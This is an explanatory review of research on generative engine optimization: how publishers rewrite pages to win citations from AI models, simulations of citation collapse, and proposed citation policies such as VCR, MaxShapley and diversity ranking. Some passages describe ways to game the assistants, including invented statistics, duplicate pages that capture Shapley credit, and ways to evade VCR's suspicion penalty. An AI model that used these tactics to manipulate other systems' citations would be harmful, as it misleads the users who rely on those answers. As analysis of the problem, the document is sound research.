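The choice of language model affected the contests more than the prompt or the ranking rule did. When Gemma 2 replaced Llama, only about half of the texts in a round were still unique by the end. An operator who tests a policy on authors simulated by a single model may therefore learn more about the model than about the policy. But all three ranking rules tested estimated how well a text matched the search, and a rule that rewarded something else might have a larger effect.

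### Chasing the winning profile

The simulated authors in CSP could read their rivals' texts. In Gao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, the authors receive only a list of features to change, much as a publisher might get from a GEO consultant. Each round has four steps:

1. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranks the pages for each question five times, in shuffled order, and the simulation averages the results.
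2. A program measures 25 features of every page, such as its length, its number of paragraphs and how densely it uses statistics. A logistic regression finds the five features most strongly associated with being in the top 10%. The winners' average values for those features form the winning profile.
3. The winners stay as they are. Each other page has about a 29% chance of a rewrite, in which GPT-5.4-mini moves it towards the profile, with instructions to keep its facts and invent nothing.
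4. Every five rounds, Claude Haiku 4.5 scores each page's accuracy, completeness and usefulness from 1 to 5.

Gao and colleagues ran their simulation for 20 rounds and repeated it with five random seeds. It covered six domains, with 20 questions in each and five to ten pages per question. They used models from three companies for ranking, rewriting and judging, which reduces the risk that a model favours its own work.

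Ranking is a proxy for citation here. To test the proxy, Gao and colleagues had the ranking model write answers with citations. A randomly chosen cited page ranked higher than an uncited one about 85% of the time.

The main measure is the rank correlation between how close a page is to the winning profile and how good it is judged to be. It would be 1 if closer pages were always judged better and 0 if there were no relationship.

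| Domain | Correlation of profile with quality | Average quality | Similarity of pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.110 → 0.063 | 3.51 → 3.62 | 0.731 → 0.720 |
| Video games | 0.129 → 0.062 | 2.27 → 2.23 | 0.334 → 0.348 |
| Books | 0.022 → 0.004 | 3.02 → 2.84 | 0.406 → 0.419 |
| Web | 0.202 → 0.095 | 2.91 → 2.83 | 0.513 → 0.517 |
| News | 0.164 → 0.060 | 2.20 → 2.19 | 0.517 → 0.524 |
| Debate | 0.104 → 0.039 | 3.03 → 3.03 | 0.626 → 0.628 |

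The correlation fell in all six domains, by an average of 0.068, so rewriting made the features that marked out a winner a worse guide to which pages were good. The statistics box in the worked example of performative prediction lost its value in the same way. Quality itself changed little in most domains, though it rose in retail and fell noticeably in books, and the pages hardly became more alike.

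The correlations were weak even at the start, so the winning profile was never a good guide to quality for authors who imitated it. Four fifths of the average decline had happened by round five, but in news the correlation was higher at round 15 than at the start. The profile's 25 features also leave out much of what makes a page good, so the ranker could still have favoured good pages for other reasons.

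Gao and colleagues used two controls to test whether chasing the profile caused the decline. In the no-rewrite control, they froze the pages and kept ranking them. The similarity of frozen pages cannot change, so this control reveals little about the correlation with quality.

The random-target control is more informative. The rewriting model made the same kind of edits, but towards randomly chosen features. Gao and colleagues ran this control in three domains, with three seeds each:

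| Domain | Change when chasing the winning profile | Change with random targets |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | −0.047 | +0.001 |
| Debate | −0.065 | +0.014 |
| News | −0.104 | −0.036 |

The declines were larger under the winning profile, which suggests that rewriting alone did not cause them. This comparison is fairer in retail and news than in debate, where the random-target runs started from a correlation of only 0.009, compared with 0.104 in the main runs, so the correlation had much less room to fall.

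Invented facts are another possible explanation. In an audit of 3,472 rewrites, a separate model found fabrication in 3.4%, and the share that passed did not fall over time. A page that never wins goes through five or six rewrites in 20 rounds, so if each rewrite carries the same independent risk, about one such page in six would gain an invented claim. Human annotators also rated 60 pages, and their scores correlated moderately (0.58) with the judging model's.

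The ranker never changes in CHASE. The simulation can show how a policy's rankings stop reflecting quality, which would give an operator a reason to replace the policy, but it can't show whether the replacement would last.

### When the sources are the assistant's own answers

Instead of studying the winners, a publisher can ask the assistant for an answer and publish that. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) simulated what happens when the assistant later finds such pages. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering with the help of retrieved documents. Both researchers work at Graphite, a growth firm with its own tool for tracking prompts.

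The experiment started with 1,019 questions, such as "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?", and pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited. In each round, a model answered the question ten times from its sources. It then expanded one or more of the answers into online articles without changing their substance, and these became sources for the next round. In one version, the new articles replaced all the sources at once. In another, they replaced one source per round. In the third and most realistic version, they joined a pool that the model searched, where they competed with the original pages.

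Druck and Smith count a question as collapsed when all ten answers to it are essentially the same. For questions that compare products, people or places, every answer must name exactly the same ones. Of 1,528 simulations, 79.6% ended in collapse. In the largest set, 742 comparison questions in the search version, the share of collapsed questions rose from 7% to 74%. When the researchers added no articles by the model, the answers did not collapse.

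Replacing just one of the original sources raised the share of comparison questions that had collapsed by the next round from 3% to 23%. Replacing all of them at once raised it only to 29%.

One reason is that the models cited their own articles far more often than other pages. In the round after the first replacement, they cited 38.9% of their own articles, compared with 9.4% of the original pages that were probably AI-written and 7.4% of those probably written by people. The models' articles answered the question more directly, but this did not account for the whole difference. Among pages with top marks for directness, organization and relevance, the models still cited 38.2% of their own and 13.3% of the others. Druck and Smith could not tell whether the cause was the articles' style or their agreement with what the model would have said anyway. They also did not test whether one model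 favours articles by another.

The answers that remained after the collapse were not necessarily the best ones. In nine runs of the Twitch question, different streamers remained each time. *Half-Life* appeared in every initial answer to a question about the best video games of all time, but in one run it appeared in none by the tenth round. A good pair of headphones could disappear from an assistant's recommendations in the same way, without any reviewer changing their mind about them.

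A collapsed answer resembles a stable policy, since an operator who checked only whether answers agreed with their sources would find nothing wrong.

Outside the simulation, people would keep publishing other pages, and many publishers who used AI would ask a different question or use a different model. Druck and Smith did not include such pages, so their collapse rates do not predict how often collapse would happen on the web. But the assistant's preference for pages it wrote itself would give publishers an easy way to get cited. A site that expanded the assistant's own list of headphones into an article might be cited more often than a site that had tested them.

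### Do competing texts become more alike?

Results conflict on whether language models make texts more alike. Language models in the CSP and LEMSS simulations made texts more alike than students did. But in Nachimovsky and Raiber's contests, students with AI tools wrote texts that were less like the previous round's than students without the tools did. In CHASE, 20 rounds of rewriting by a language model barely changed how similar the pages were.

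The mix of authors probably explains part of the conflict. In each CSP contest, every author was the same model with nearly the same instructions. The students who used AI tools chose their own prompts and brought their own ideas. They were also competing for three searches, which gave them a reason to cover more material.

Nachimovsky and Raiber measured similarity by the words that texts shared, which may matter too. A student without AI tools might paste a sentence from the winning text, while a model given the same text might paraphrase that sentence. The paraphrase would count as more original even if it contained the same information. This cannot explain the CSP result, since Mordo and colleagues found the same pattern with measures based on meaning.

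CHASE differs because its rewriting model never saw the winning pages. The model learned, for example, that winners had more paragraphs, and it had to keep each page's own facts. Two headphone reviews can adopt the same layout and still recommend different headphones, so a measure based on meaning would hardly change. Most pages were also not revised in any given round.

Druck and Smith mainly measured how similar the answers were, so their result and the one from CHASE can both be true. A reviewer who copies a winner's layout still has findings the assistant can use, but an article that begins as the assistant's own answer may contain none.

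## Experiments that rewrite one page and count its citations

When every author revises at once, it is hard to tell which edit gained a citation. Researchers can isolate an edit's effect by changing one page, leaving competing pages alone, and asking the assistant the same question before and after. The change in the page's citations measures how much the assistant's citation policy rewards a publisher for making that edit.

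### The first GEO experiments

Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues named generative engine optimization in *GEO* (2023) and ran the first experiments on it. For each of 1,000 test questions, they fetched the top five Google results and had GPT-3.5 write an answer from them with citations. Then they chose one of the five pages at random, had GPT-3.5 rewrite it in one of nine ways and generated the answer again.

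The main measure was the page's share of the answer. If 30 words of a 100-word answer are in sentences that cite the page, its share is 30%. A sentence that cites two pages splits its words between them. Sentences near the top get more weight because people are more likely to read them.

| Rewrite | Share of the answer | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3% | |
| Quotations | 27.2% | +41% |
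| Statistics | 25.2% | +31% |
| More fluent prose | 24.7% | +28% |
| References to sources | 24.6% | +27% |
| Technical terms | 22.7% | +18% |
| Simpler language | 22.0% | +14% |
| More authoritative tone | 21.3% | +10% |
| Unusual words | 20.5% | +6% |
| Keywords from the question | 17.7% | −8% |

Aggarwal and colleagues summed this up as a boost in visibility of "up to 40%". *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a critical survey of the field, rejects that figure as a general claim because it is the largest relative gain on one measure in one set-up. In absolute terms, the best edit increased a page's share of an answer by 8 percentage points, and the page already had a good chance of appearing in that answer.

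Many of the added claims were probably false. One rewritten page now said that the use of robots had risen 70% over the last decade, and another credited a figure on Swiss chocolate to an "International Chocolate Consumption Research Group". Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* that the prompt for adding statistics allows hypothetical data. When they used it on descriptions of 80 fictional products, a checking model flagged all 80 for numbers that the products' specifications did not support.

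### Why later tests found smaller gains

Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *C-SEO Bench*, tried most of the same rewrites, and two of their own, in six domains ranging from Amazon products to debate questions. They measured how many places earlier the assistant cited the page after the edit. With GPT-4o-mini writing the answers, only three of 54 combinations of edit and domain produced a statistically significant gain:

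- A summary for language models at the top of the page moved it up 0.36 places in retail and 0.24 in video games.
- A combination of the older edits moved it up 0.18 places in retail.

No edit reliably helped on the question-answering tasks, and none helped anywhere when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the answers. Adding statistics often did harm, moving pages back by about half a place on web questions and 0.8 places on debate questions with both models.

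The effects on individual pages varied widely around these averages. In retail, the summary moved 26% of pages up and 13% down, and left 61% where they were. A publisher who can test each edit and discard the failures could therefore gain more than the average.

Puerto and colleagues attribute the conflict with the 2023 results to the choice of measure, since a page can fill more of an answer without the assistant citing it earlier. They also argue that the original gains weaken when the measure accounts for position, but the 2023 figures hardly support this, because quotations raised a page's share of the answer's words by 43% and its position-weighted share by 41%.

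Moving a page to the front of the material the model read had a much larger effect than any rewrite. The page gained 2.8 places in retail and 0.9 on web questions. But the size of this effect may depend on the set-up. In *AI Citation Test Finds Source Order Matters Less Than It Looks*, Southern (2026) reported on a controlled test in which source order mattered less than it appeared to in the raw data.

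### Why pages go uncited

In December, Southern's article *Adding Stats & Quotes Barely Moved AI Citations, Study Finds* (2026) covered another test of common rewrites, in which targeted fixes increased citations more than adding statistics or quotations did. The description matches Tian and colleagues' work on AgentGEO, which first appeared in March.

The main measure was whether the assistant cited a page at all. The experiment used 204 web pages, with 40 test questions for each. For every question, GPT-4.1-mini received five pages from a search, followed by the target page. In one version it cited pages as it wrote, and in the other it selected passages first and wrote from those.

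| Edit | Citation rate, citing while writing | Citation rate, selecting passages first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6% | 60.2% |
| Quotations | 59.0% | 60.0% |
| Statistics | 60.5% | 59.5% |
| Keywords | 62.4% | 65.6% |
| AutoGEO (learned rules) | 68.8% | 66.0% |
| Simpler language | 71.1% | 65.3% |
| AgentGEO (targeted repairs) | 79.5% | 70.0% |

Adding quotations was the best edit in 2023 but among the weakest here, while adding keywords went from harmful to mildly helpful. A publisher cannot safely assume that an edit that worked on one assistant will work on another.

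Tian and colleagues compared 949 pairs of pages to find out why some pages go uncited. Both pages in a pair had come up for the same question, but the assistant had cited only one. A language model assigned each uncited page to the first of their four kinds of failure that applied. The system could not read 23.6% of the pages, and 65.5% did not address the question. Another 5.4% presented the answer badly, and 5.5% went uncited for reasons outside the page. Human annotators agreed with the model on 84% of a sample. These figures help explain why polishing the prose has so little effect, since a more authoritative tone does not make a page readable to the assistant or relevant to the question.

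AgentGEO chooses one of seven repair tools according to the diagnosis. For parsing problems, it can separate the main text from menus and advertisements. For a missing answer, it can insert specific facts or rewrite the opening to address the question. For poor presentation, it can add headings, move figures from the prose into a table, put a short answer at the top, or summarize material from further down the page. The headphone site might need only a plain-text table of its noise measurements.

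These repairs changed about 5% of a page, compared with 25% for the other methods. They cost about 49 cents per page, so a site with 200 reviews could repair them all for under $100. The benefit was smaller with a stronger model, GPT-4.1, which cited 77.0% of a 50-page sample before the repairs and 84.7% after.

Some pages stayed uncited no matter how AgentGEO revised them. For example, it added prerequisites and learning outcomes to a university's page about a machine learning course, but the assistant still cited Coursera when asked for the best online courses. Tian and colleagues suspect that Coursera's reputation was the reason.

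### Rewards that differ between assistants

In *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively*, Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) built AutoGEO to learn an assistant's preferences from its answers. For each question, the system takes the two retrieved pages whose shares of the answer differ most. A language model explains why one had the larger share and condenses the explanation into a few points. It then merges the points from thousands of questions into a short list of rules, and another model rewrites pages to follow them.

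Wu and colleagues derived rules for rewriting pages to suit versions of Gemini, GPT and Claude. The rules varied considerably between subjects, and each model had some of its own. Using a model's own rules worked better than using one set for all of them. On average, AutoGEO raised the visibility measures by 36%.

The rewrites also kept the assistant's answers useful, according to scores for relevance, faithfulness, clarity and insight. In Tian and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1's answers with AutoGEO's pages were about as clear and insightful as before, and more of their content was relevant to the question.

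The rewrites kept little of the original wording. Only about 18% of the distinct words across the two versions of a page appeared in both. General rules can also hurt pages that were doing well. AutoGEO lowered the citation rate in five of ten topics, and from 78% to 69% on a system that searches repeatedly before answering.

Kong and colleagues found an even sharper difference between models. For each of 80 fictional brands, they published six versions of a product with the same specifications and nearly the same price but different descriptions and reviews. One was the original and five came from different GEO methods. The most successful method, CORE, adds text to a description and keeps revising it according to the resulting rankings. ChatGPT put CORE's version first for 76% of brands, Grok for 68% and Gemini for 66%.

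Claude Sonnet 5.5 put it first for only 3% and usually ranked it last. Claude preferred the unedited original, which ChatGPT tended to rank at the bottom. Claude received the text directly instead of opening web pages, but so did GPT-4o and DeepSeek, and both preferred CORE. The same edit could therefore gain the headphone site readers from one assistant and lose it readers from another.

CORE's lead varied between runs. With equal prices, Gemini put CORE first for 83% of brands when the links were in random order, but for only 24% and 29% in runs with two fixed orders. The two fixed orders were exact opposites, so a simple preference for links near the top or bottom does not explain the drop.

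### Tests that skip retrieval

Chen and Koudas object that studies of generative engine optimization (GEO) skip retrieval. This is true of nearly all these experiments, which give the assistant the edited page directly. *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) describes using a fixed set of retrieved pages as the standard way to compare GEO methods. Fixing the set separates the effect of the edit from changes in the search results, but it can overstate a gain because a real search might not return the edited page.

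Suppose a search retrieves the headphone review 30% of the time and the assistant cites it in half of those cases, for an overall citation rate of 15%. If a rewrite lowers the retrieval rate to 25% but raises the citation rate when the page is retrieved to 60%, the overall rate is still 15%. A test with fixed candidates would report a 20% improvement because it would measure only the rise from 50% to 60%.

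The tests on commercial assistants also did not measure whether the assistant would find the pages on its own. Aggarwal and colleagues uploaded their pages to Perplexity as files because they could not tell it which websites to read. Tian and colleagues put their pages online and told ChatGPT to fetch them, and the citation rate rose from 39% to 48%. Kong and colleagues also published live pages, but supplied the addresses of the products or of the brand's page.

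When researchers do include retrieval, the results vary. Kong and colleagues' benchmark, SAGEO Arena, returns rewritten pages to a searchable collection and shows that gains at the answer-writing stage can be lost at earlier stages. In Tian and colleagues' test of AgentGEO, by contrast, each page competed with 50 others for ten places, and the repairs raised its chance of retrieval from 52% to 67% and its overall citation rate from 44% to 60%. Better retrieval alone would account for more than four fifths of the citation gain.

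The kind of edit may explain the difference. AgentGEO often adds names and facts that the question calls for, which can help a page rank higher in this test because its search system, BM25, ranks pages by matching words. Replacing matching words with synonyms could lower the page's rank. Commercial search systems also use other signals, so the test is probably better evidence that retrieval matters than of how large the gain would be.

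### When every rival makes the same edit

Puerto and colleagues gradually increased the share of competing pages that adopted an edit. Early adopters gained the most, and the average gain fell towards zero as adoption approached 100%. This is largely arithmetic, since ten pages cannot all move up a list of ten, and their shares of an answer must add up to 100%.

An edit can shift visibility between sources even when all of them receive it. Aggarwal and colleagues rewrote all five sources for each question at once. When they added references, the page that Google ranked first lost 30% of its visibility on average, while the page ranked fifth gained 115%. Adding statistics or quotations had a similar effect.

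Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that GEO could help small publishers compete with large ones, but their percentages overstate how much credit moved between pages, because a page with a small share of the answer needs only a few more words to double it. The assistant also read only the top five results, so the fifth could benefit from a rewrite, but a small site on Google's third page would have gained nothing.

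Nobody has run this test on the simple citation rate, which could rise for everyone if the assistant cited more pages. But if the number of citations is fixed, a publisher gains from an edit only until its rivals copy it, and one that refuses to edit falls behind. The effect on readers lasts longer. If every headphone site makes the same edit, none gains an advantage, but their reviews become easier to understand if the edit explains the findings more plainly, and less reliable if it adds invented statistics.

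### Which of the rewarded edits are improvements

Adding statistics would improve the headphone site, because its writers have real measurements to add. In the experiments, adding statistics was usually a way to game the assistant, since a language model supplied the numbers without measuring anything. A more authoritative tone, unusual words and extra keywords also add no information. These three changes mostly brought small gains in citations, and the gains differed from test to test.

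Simpler language and a direct answer at the top of a page help people as well as assistants. Repairing a page's code may change nothing for a person with an ordinary browser, but it helps the assistant's users if the assistant can then give them the headphone site's measurements.

Inserting missing facts is harder to classify. If the headphone site copies a rival's result for aircraft noise, its page becomes more complete, but the web gains no new test results. An assistant that rewards this encourages every site to cover the same facts and gives none of them a reason to find new ones.

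Repairs may also increase citations of pages that contain false facts. Tian and colleagues put altered figures or invented statistics into 13 pages, then ran AgentGEO on them. The assistant cited these pages in 74% of answers before the repairs and 85% after. It repeated a false claim in six of the 130 answers both before and after.

Better answers would be stronger evidence of improvement than more citations. AgentGEO's repairs made GPT-4.1-mini's answers more relevant, but hardly changed the relevance of GPT-4.1's answers and slightly lowered their scores for clarity and insight, even though the repaired pages received more citations. GPT-4.1, the stronger model, could apparently write an equally good answer without the repairs, so their main effect was to change which publishers it cited.

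## Tests of citation policies designed for writers who respond

An operator who sees publishers gaining citations from edits that don't improve answers can try to reward something harder to fake. Researchers have proposed several such policies. A realistic test has to let publishers learn the policy and respond, and the policy must use only data that an assistant has.

### Credit for facts the original page supports

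In *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine*, Xu, Guo and Xiong (2026) first simulated a more ordinary defence. Over five rounds, a simulated publisher used AutoGEO to rewrite pages for product searches. The assistant's operator compared the old and new versions, identified the patterns in the rewriting and warned the model about them. It also moved suspicious pages later in the model's input.

The warning soon lost most of its effect. The rewritten pages became worse than the originals, and the answers based on them also got worse. One page about video games came to include the phrase "over 100 unique dinosaurs", and by the fifth round a checking model found four to six claims on it that the original did not support.

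A harsher penalty would not necessarily help, because careful testers and manipulators may both fill their pages with figures and tables. In a simplified model, Xu and colleagues show that the operator's best penalty is

α* = (*B* − *C*ρ)/*K*, or zero if that is negative

Here ρ is the correlation between a page's quality and its signs of manipulation. *B* is how much visibility a small penalty takes from manipulated pages, *C* is the harm from penalizing good pages by mistake, and *K* is how quickly the benefit of raising the penalty shrinks. With *B* at 0.3, *C* at 0.5 and *K* at 1, the best penalty is 0.3 when ρ is 0 and 0.1 when ρ is 0.4. Once ρ reaches 0.6, the best penalty is zero.

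Their alternative, verifiable-content rewards (VCR), combines the penalty with a credit. A language model compares two versions of a page and counts the facts that the old version supports and the new one makes easier to find. In their example, a rewritten page about earbuds earns credit for the eight-hour battery life, the sweat resistance and the weight, but not for the phrase "industry-leading". Each page then gets a score:

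- credit = λ × (*c* × *n*, up to a cap), where *n* is the number of facts, *c* is the credit per fact and λ is the strength of the reward
- suspicion = how closely the page matches known manipulation patterns × the size of its recent edit
- score = suspicion − credit

The assistant reads the pages with the lowest scores first, along with a warning about the patterns. It can still cite any of them.

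Suppose each fact lowers a page's score by 0.1, lower scores rank first, and the headphone site moves three noise measurements from the bottom of a review to the top. If the match is 0.4 and the edit size is 0.5, the suspicion is their product, 0.2, and subtracting 0.3 for the three facts gives a score of −0.1. A rival that makes an equally large and suspicious edit but adds only praise scores 0.2. An unedited page scores 0, so the headphone site now ranks ahead of it.

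### What VCR's lead measures

Xu and colleagues tested VCR on three benchmarks, covering product searches, general questions and research questions. Each benchmark had up to 1,000 questions with five pages each, and three models wrote the answers. They compared VCR with the warning, a filter that removed suspicious pages and a filter that deleted certain phrases.

The main measure, Net, adds two percentages. One is the share of the rewritten pages' visibility that the defence removes. The other is how far the remaining visibility is above or below that of the original pages. VCR had the highest Net in all nine combinations of benchmark and model, beating the next best defence by an average of 12.1 points. Its lead ranged from 2.2 points with GPT-4o-mini on research questions to 24.1 with Claude Haiku 4.5 on product searches. On product searches, VCR also came first against each of the five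 rewriting methods: AutoGEO, RAID, IF-GEO, SAGEO and the older technique of adding statistics.

However, Net is a poor measure of protection. If rewriting raises a page's visibility from 100 to 120, Net is 16.7 when a defence brings visibility back to 100, compared with 20 when the operator does nothing.

The table below works back from the reported percentages for product searches with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, setting the original pages' visibility at 100.

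| Defence | Rewritten pages, defence off | Rewritten pages, defence on | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 101 | 98 | 0.7 |
| Removing suspicious pages | 99 | 49 | −0.6 |
| Deleting phrases | 99 | 100 | −1.0 |
| VCR | 119 | 102 | 16.6 |

VCR's Net is high mainly because the rewrites made under it would have gained 19% in visibility without any defence. The rewrites made under the other defences would have gained almost nothing, so those defences had little to undo.

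The quality scores are better evidence for VCR. A language model scored pages from 0 to 1, and those rewritten under VCR averaged 0.760, compared with 0.724 to 0.741 under the other defences. The page about video games ended with one unsupported claim instead of four to six. Three judging models also gave the VCR rewrites 8% to 14% more credit for supported facts than rewrites made under the warning. But the answers barely improved, scoring 0.520 compared with 0.506 to 0.515.

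### How an informed publisher could exploit VCR

In one test, Xu and colleagues told the simulated publisher the VCR rule and let it keep optimizing. VCR's Net fell but stayed well above the warning's. In another test, the publisher put up a second page to support its invented claims. When the checking model relied on that page, it missed many of them, so VCR relies only on the original page.

The simulated publisher could only rewrite pages that the researchers gave it, whereas a real publisher also controls the first version. The headphone site could earn credit by publishing a review with its measurements at the bottom and later moving them to the top, while a site that put them at the top from the start would earn none. A dishonest site could invent a measurement for the first version and make it more prominent later. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a false claim in the earlier version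 can earn credit.

Posting the rewrite at a new address might work even better. The algorithm from Xu and colleagues multiplies suspicion by the size of the edit and sets that size to zero if it has not observed an edit, so a new page would escape the suspicion penalty. This contradicts their statement that new pages would face only that penalty.

VCR also doesn't reward new work. If the two reviewers test a pair of headphones again and add the result, the earlier version of the page cannot support it. They get no credit, and the edit may look suspicious. VCR therefore works better for reference pages with hard-to-find facts than for reviews that need fresh measurements.

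A search company that crawls the web regularly could keep the earlier versions of pages that VCR needs. An assistant that fetches pages only when someone asks a question would often have no earlier versions. Comparing versions need not slow down answers, because the operator can do it in advance.

VCR also has no guarantee, as the linear rule does, that publishers will settle. The proofs for VCR cover only small changes around a steady state, although visibility stayed level when Xu and colleagues extended one run to eight rounds.

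### Credit according to contribution

*MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) rewards each source according to its Shapley value, which Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz also used for choosing reviews. A source's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the value of the answer, averaged over every order in which the sources could be added. This is the only way to divide credit that meets four conditions. The credits add up to the whole value, interchangeable sources get the same credit, a source that adds nothing gets nothing, and if the value is a sum of parts, a source's credit is the sum of its credits for the parts.

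Calculating the Shapley value directly takes a lot of computation because the usual method has a model write and judge an answer for every subset of the sources. Six sources form 64 subsets, and 20 form more than a million. The judgments can also be inconsistent. In one case, a model scored two answers with the same facts and nearly the same wording at 0.3 and 1.0.

MaxShapley avoids writing all these answers. A language model splits the finished answer into key points and scores how well each source supports each point, from 0 to 1. For each point, the value of a set of sources is the highest score among them. MaxShapley then calculates each source's credit from these values.

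Suppose the answer says that a pair of headphones blocks most engine noise, and three sites support this with scores of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. All three share the first 0.3 equally, the two better sites share the next 0.3 equally, and the best site gets the last 0.3. Their credits are 0.1, 0.25 and 0.55.

Patel and colleagues tested MaxShapley on 295 questions from three datasets, with six sources per question. They compared the sources that earned the most credit with those that two people had marked as relevant. On MuSiQUE, a set of questions that require facts from several pages, the overlap was 0.88 out of 1. MaxShapley used 5.4% as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as the full calculation. KernelSHAP, a standard approximation, needed about 15 times as many tokens as MaxShapley for a similar result.

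MaxShapley's ranking of sources agreed strongly with the ranking from the full calculation on two datasets and moderately on the third, which had more confusing sources. The computation MaxShapley needs grows in proportion to the number of sources, and Patel and colleagues say it may still be too much for some commercial systems.

MaxShapley needs the question, the sources and the answer, which every assistant has. The method also fits the advice in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* to reward citations only when they have factual support. But a source can support an answer and still be false. If a site invents a noise figure and the answer repeats it, the site fully supports that key point.

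### The gain from a second copy

If credit follows the Shapley value, a publisher could earn more of it by posting the same facts twice. *A Marketplace for Data* (2018) describes this problem for sellers of data. Suppose the headphone site and a magazine both have the one measurement that an answer needs. Whichever source is added first contributes all the value, and each is first in half of the possible orders, so each earns 1/2. If the magazine puts a second copy on another website, the answer is no better, but there are now three identical sources, and each is first in a third of the orders. The magazine now earns 2/3 and the headphone site 1/3. With nine copies, the magazine would earn 90%.

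MaxShapley's formula gives exactly these shares. Patel and colleagues argue that counting only the best source for each key point avoids rewarding near-duplicates too much. This stops copies from raising the total credit for a point, but the copier still gets a larger share. They suggest removing duplicates or grouping related sources, but only for a variant that gives extra credit when sources confirm each other. They did not test either remedy, or any publisher trying to increase its credit.

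The problem is hard to avoid with the Shapley value. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves that copying never lowers a participant's total credit when copies add no value and each source adds less value as others join. Both conditions hold for MaxShapley.

Changing how the operator measures value can help remove the reward for copying. *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) describes an experiment in which two parties supplied data for a program that recognizes digits, and one of them added up to four copies of its own data. That party's total credit rose with each copy, while the honest party's fell. A different measure of value removed the gain. However, the experiment used exact copies, not paraphrases, which a publisher can produce with a language model.

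An assistant could instead group all pages that state the same fact and divide the credit among their owners, but it would need to know who owns each website. Even then, a magazine that copied the headphone site's measurement would get as much credit as the site that made it. To favour the site that made the measurement, the assistant would need to know who published it first, which again requires a record of earlier pages.

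A simpler rule, leave-one-out, credits each source with the value the answer would lose without it. It has the opposite flaw, because if two sites have the same measurement, removing either one takes nothing from the answer, and both get zero credit. A magazine could reduce the headphone site's credit to zero by copying its result.

### Rankings that favour variety

A ranking can discourage copies by giving less weight to pages that resemble those above them. Mordo and colleagues tested this in the student contests that they later used to check their simulated authors, with 40 students and 15 searches. For each search, one group's texts were in a contest based on relevance alone. The other group competed under maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which fills first place by relevance and then scores each remaining text as

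0.5 × relevance − 0.5 × similarity to the most similar text already ranked

Students whose texts were ranked by MMR copied winners less and wrote more varied texts than students ranked by relevance alone. Under MMR, a first-place text fell to third in the next round 23% of the time, compared with 3% under relevance alone. Mordo and colleagues explain that when a close copy overtook the winner, MMR marked the old winner down for resembling the copy. The two rules were about equally good at ranking relevant texts first.

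But the students did not know the ranking rule, or even that there were two rules. *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (Reinman, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) analyses publishers who do know the rule. One of the rules it covers, xQuAD, favours pages that cover what higher-ranked pages have missed. Suppose half of all readers care about noise and half about comfort. The best first page gives both topics equal space. That page leaves both groups equally underserved, so the best second page also gives both topics equal space, and every publisher ends up writing the same page.

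If three quarters of readers care about noise, three publishers may have no equilibrium under xQuAD. A version of MMR always gives two publishers an equilibrium in which their pages differ, but it doesn't always do so for three.

Reinman and colleagues propose ranking each page by the benefit it gives a reader who has already seen the pages above it. If publishers also earn that benefit, the game always has an equilibrium. In the example where three quarters of readers care about noise, a page at 0 is only about noise and a page at 1 is only about comfort. When the benefit is coverage, the first and third publishers settle at 0.25 and the second at 0.75. The pages are stable and cover both subjects, but two are identical. A version that rewards novelty guarantees an equilibrium in which all the pages differ.

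These are proofs, and no one has yet reported a contest in which writers face the new rule. The rule also breaks ties in a fixed order, so one publisher always has first claim on the most popular position. To use the rule, an assistant would have to estimate what different readers want when they ask the same question, which its operator could do from past searches.

Rewarding variety can also discourage useful confirmation. If a second reviewer tests the same headphones and gets the same result, the two pages will look alike. An assistant that marks the second page down treats an independent test much like a copy.

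### Random selection

Ben Basat and colleagues showed in theory that a partly random ranking can serve readers better once publishers respond to it. *Towards FairRAG* (2026) tested random ranking as a way to give demographic groups fairer exposure in an AI system that answers from retrieved documents. The random method with the most balanced answers also had the lowest utility of the methods tested. The documents stayed fixed, so the experiment shows that randomness can lower utility, but not whether it encourages publishers to write better or more varied pages.

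Under random selection, a publisher gains less from narrowly beating a rival but can gain from posting more pages. If an assistant picks one of five equally good pages at random, a publisher with one of them has a 20% chance of being cited. Posting a copy of that page raises the chance to 33%. Random selection needs no special data, but it has the same copying problem as the Shapley value unless the assistant can recognize copies.

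### Filters that remove suspected manipulation

Xu and colleagues compared VCR with two filters that act on a detector's verdict. One filter deleted 24 phrases, such as "expert-curated", and had little effect in most settings. A publisher who knew the list could easily choose other words.

The other filter removed every page with a suspicion score above 0.45. With Claude Haiku 4.5 on research questions, it cut the rewritten pages' visibility to about 14% of the originals'. With GPT-4o-mini on the same benchmark, the rewritten pages were 20% more visible than the originals. The simulated publisher could adapt to both filters over the five rounds, but it did not compete with other publishers who were adapting too.

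A filter can also exclude good writing. Many of the early patterns that the operator's model marked as suspicious under VCR were ordinary virtues, such as answering the question directly. In the fifth round, one list still included a preference for "factual, specific, quantifiable details". A filter based on that list could remove the headphone site because it publishes measurements.

*GEO-Flag* (2026) describes direct detection of generative engine optimization (GEO) as underexplored. Detectors may also go out of date. *Scoring Without the Engine* (2026) tested the three strongest GEO edits from 2023 on ten families of current AI systems and found that none changed citations. A filter trained to catch those edits could remove pages that had gained nothing from them, including some whose statistics were real.

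## What past changes in search ranking did to web publishing

Search engines have been changing how they rank pages for decades. Each change can serve as a natural experiment. Researchers don't control the change, but it alters publishers' incentives at a known time, so they can compare what publishers did before and after it.

Even if nothing else changed at about the same time, better search results after a ranking update don't necessarily mean that publishers wrote better pages. Results can improve the day after an update because the search engine chooses differently from the pages that already exist. More of the figures on these changes describe what search engines displayed than what publishers did.

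### Panda and the content farms

By early 2011, Google faced complaints that its results contained too many pages from content farms, sites that produced articles mainly to attract searchers. eWeek said Google's response mainly targeted sites like Demand Media's eHow, which published solid articles as well as poor ones.

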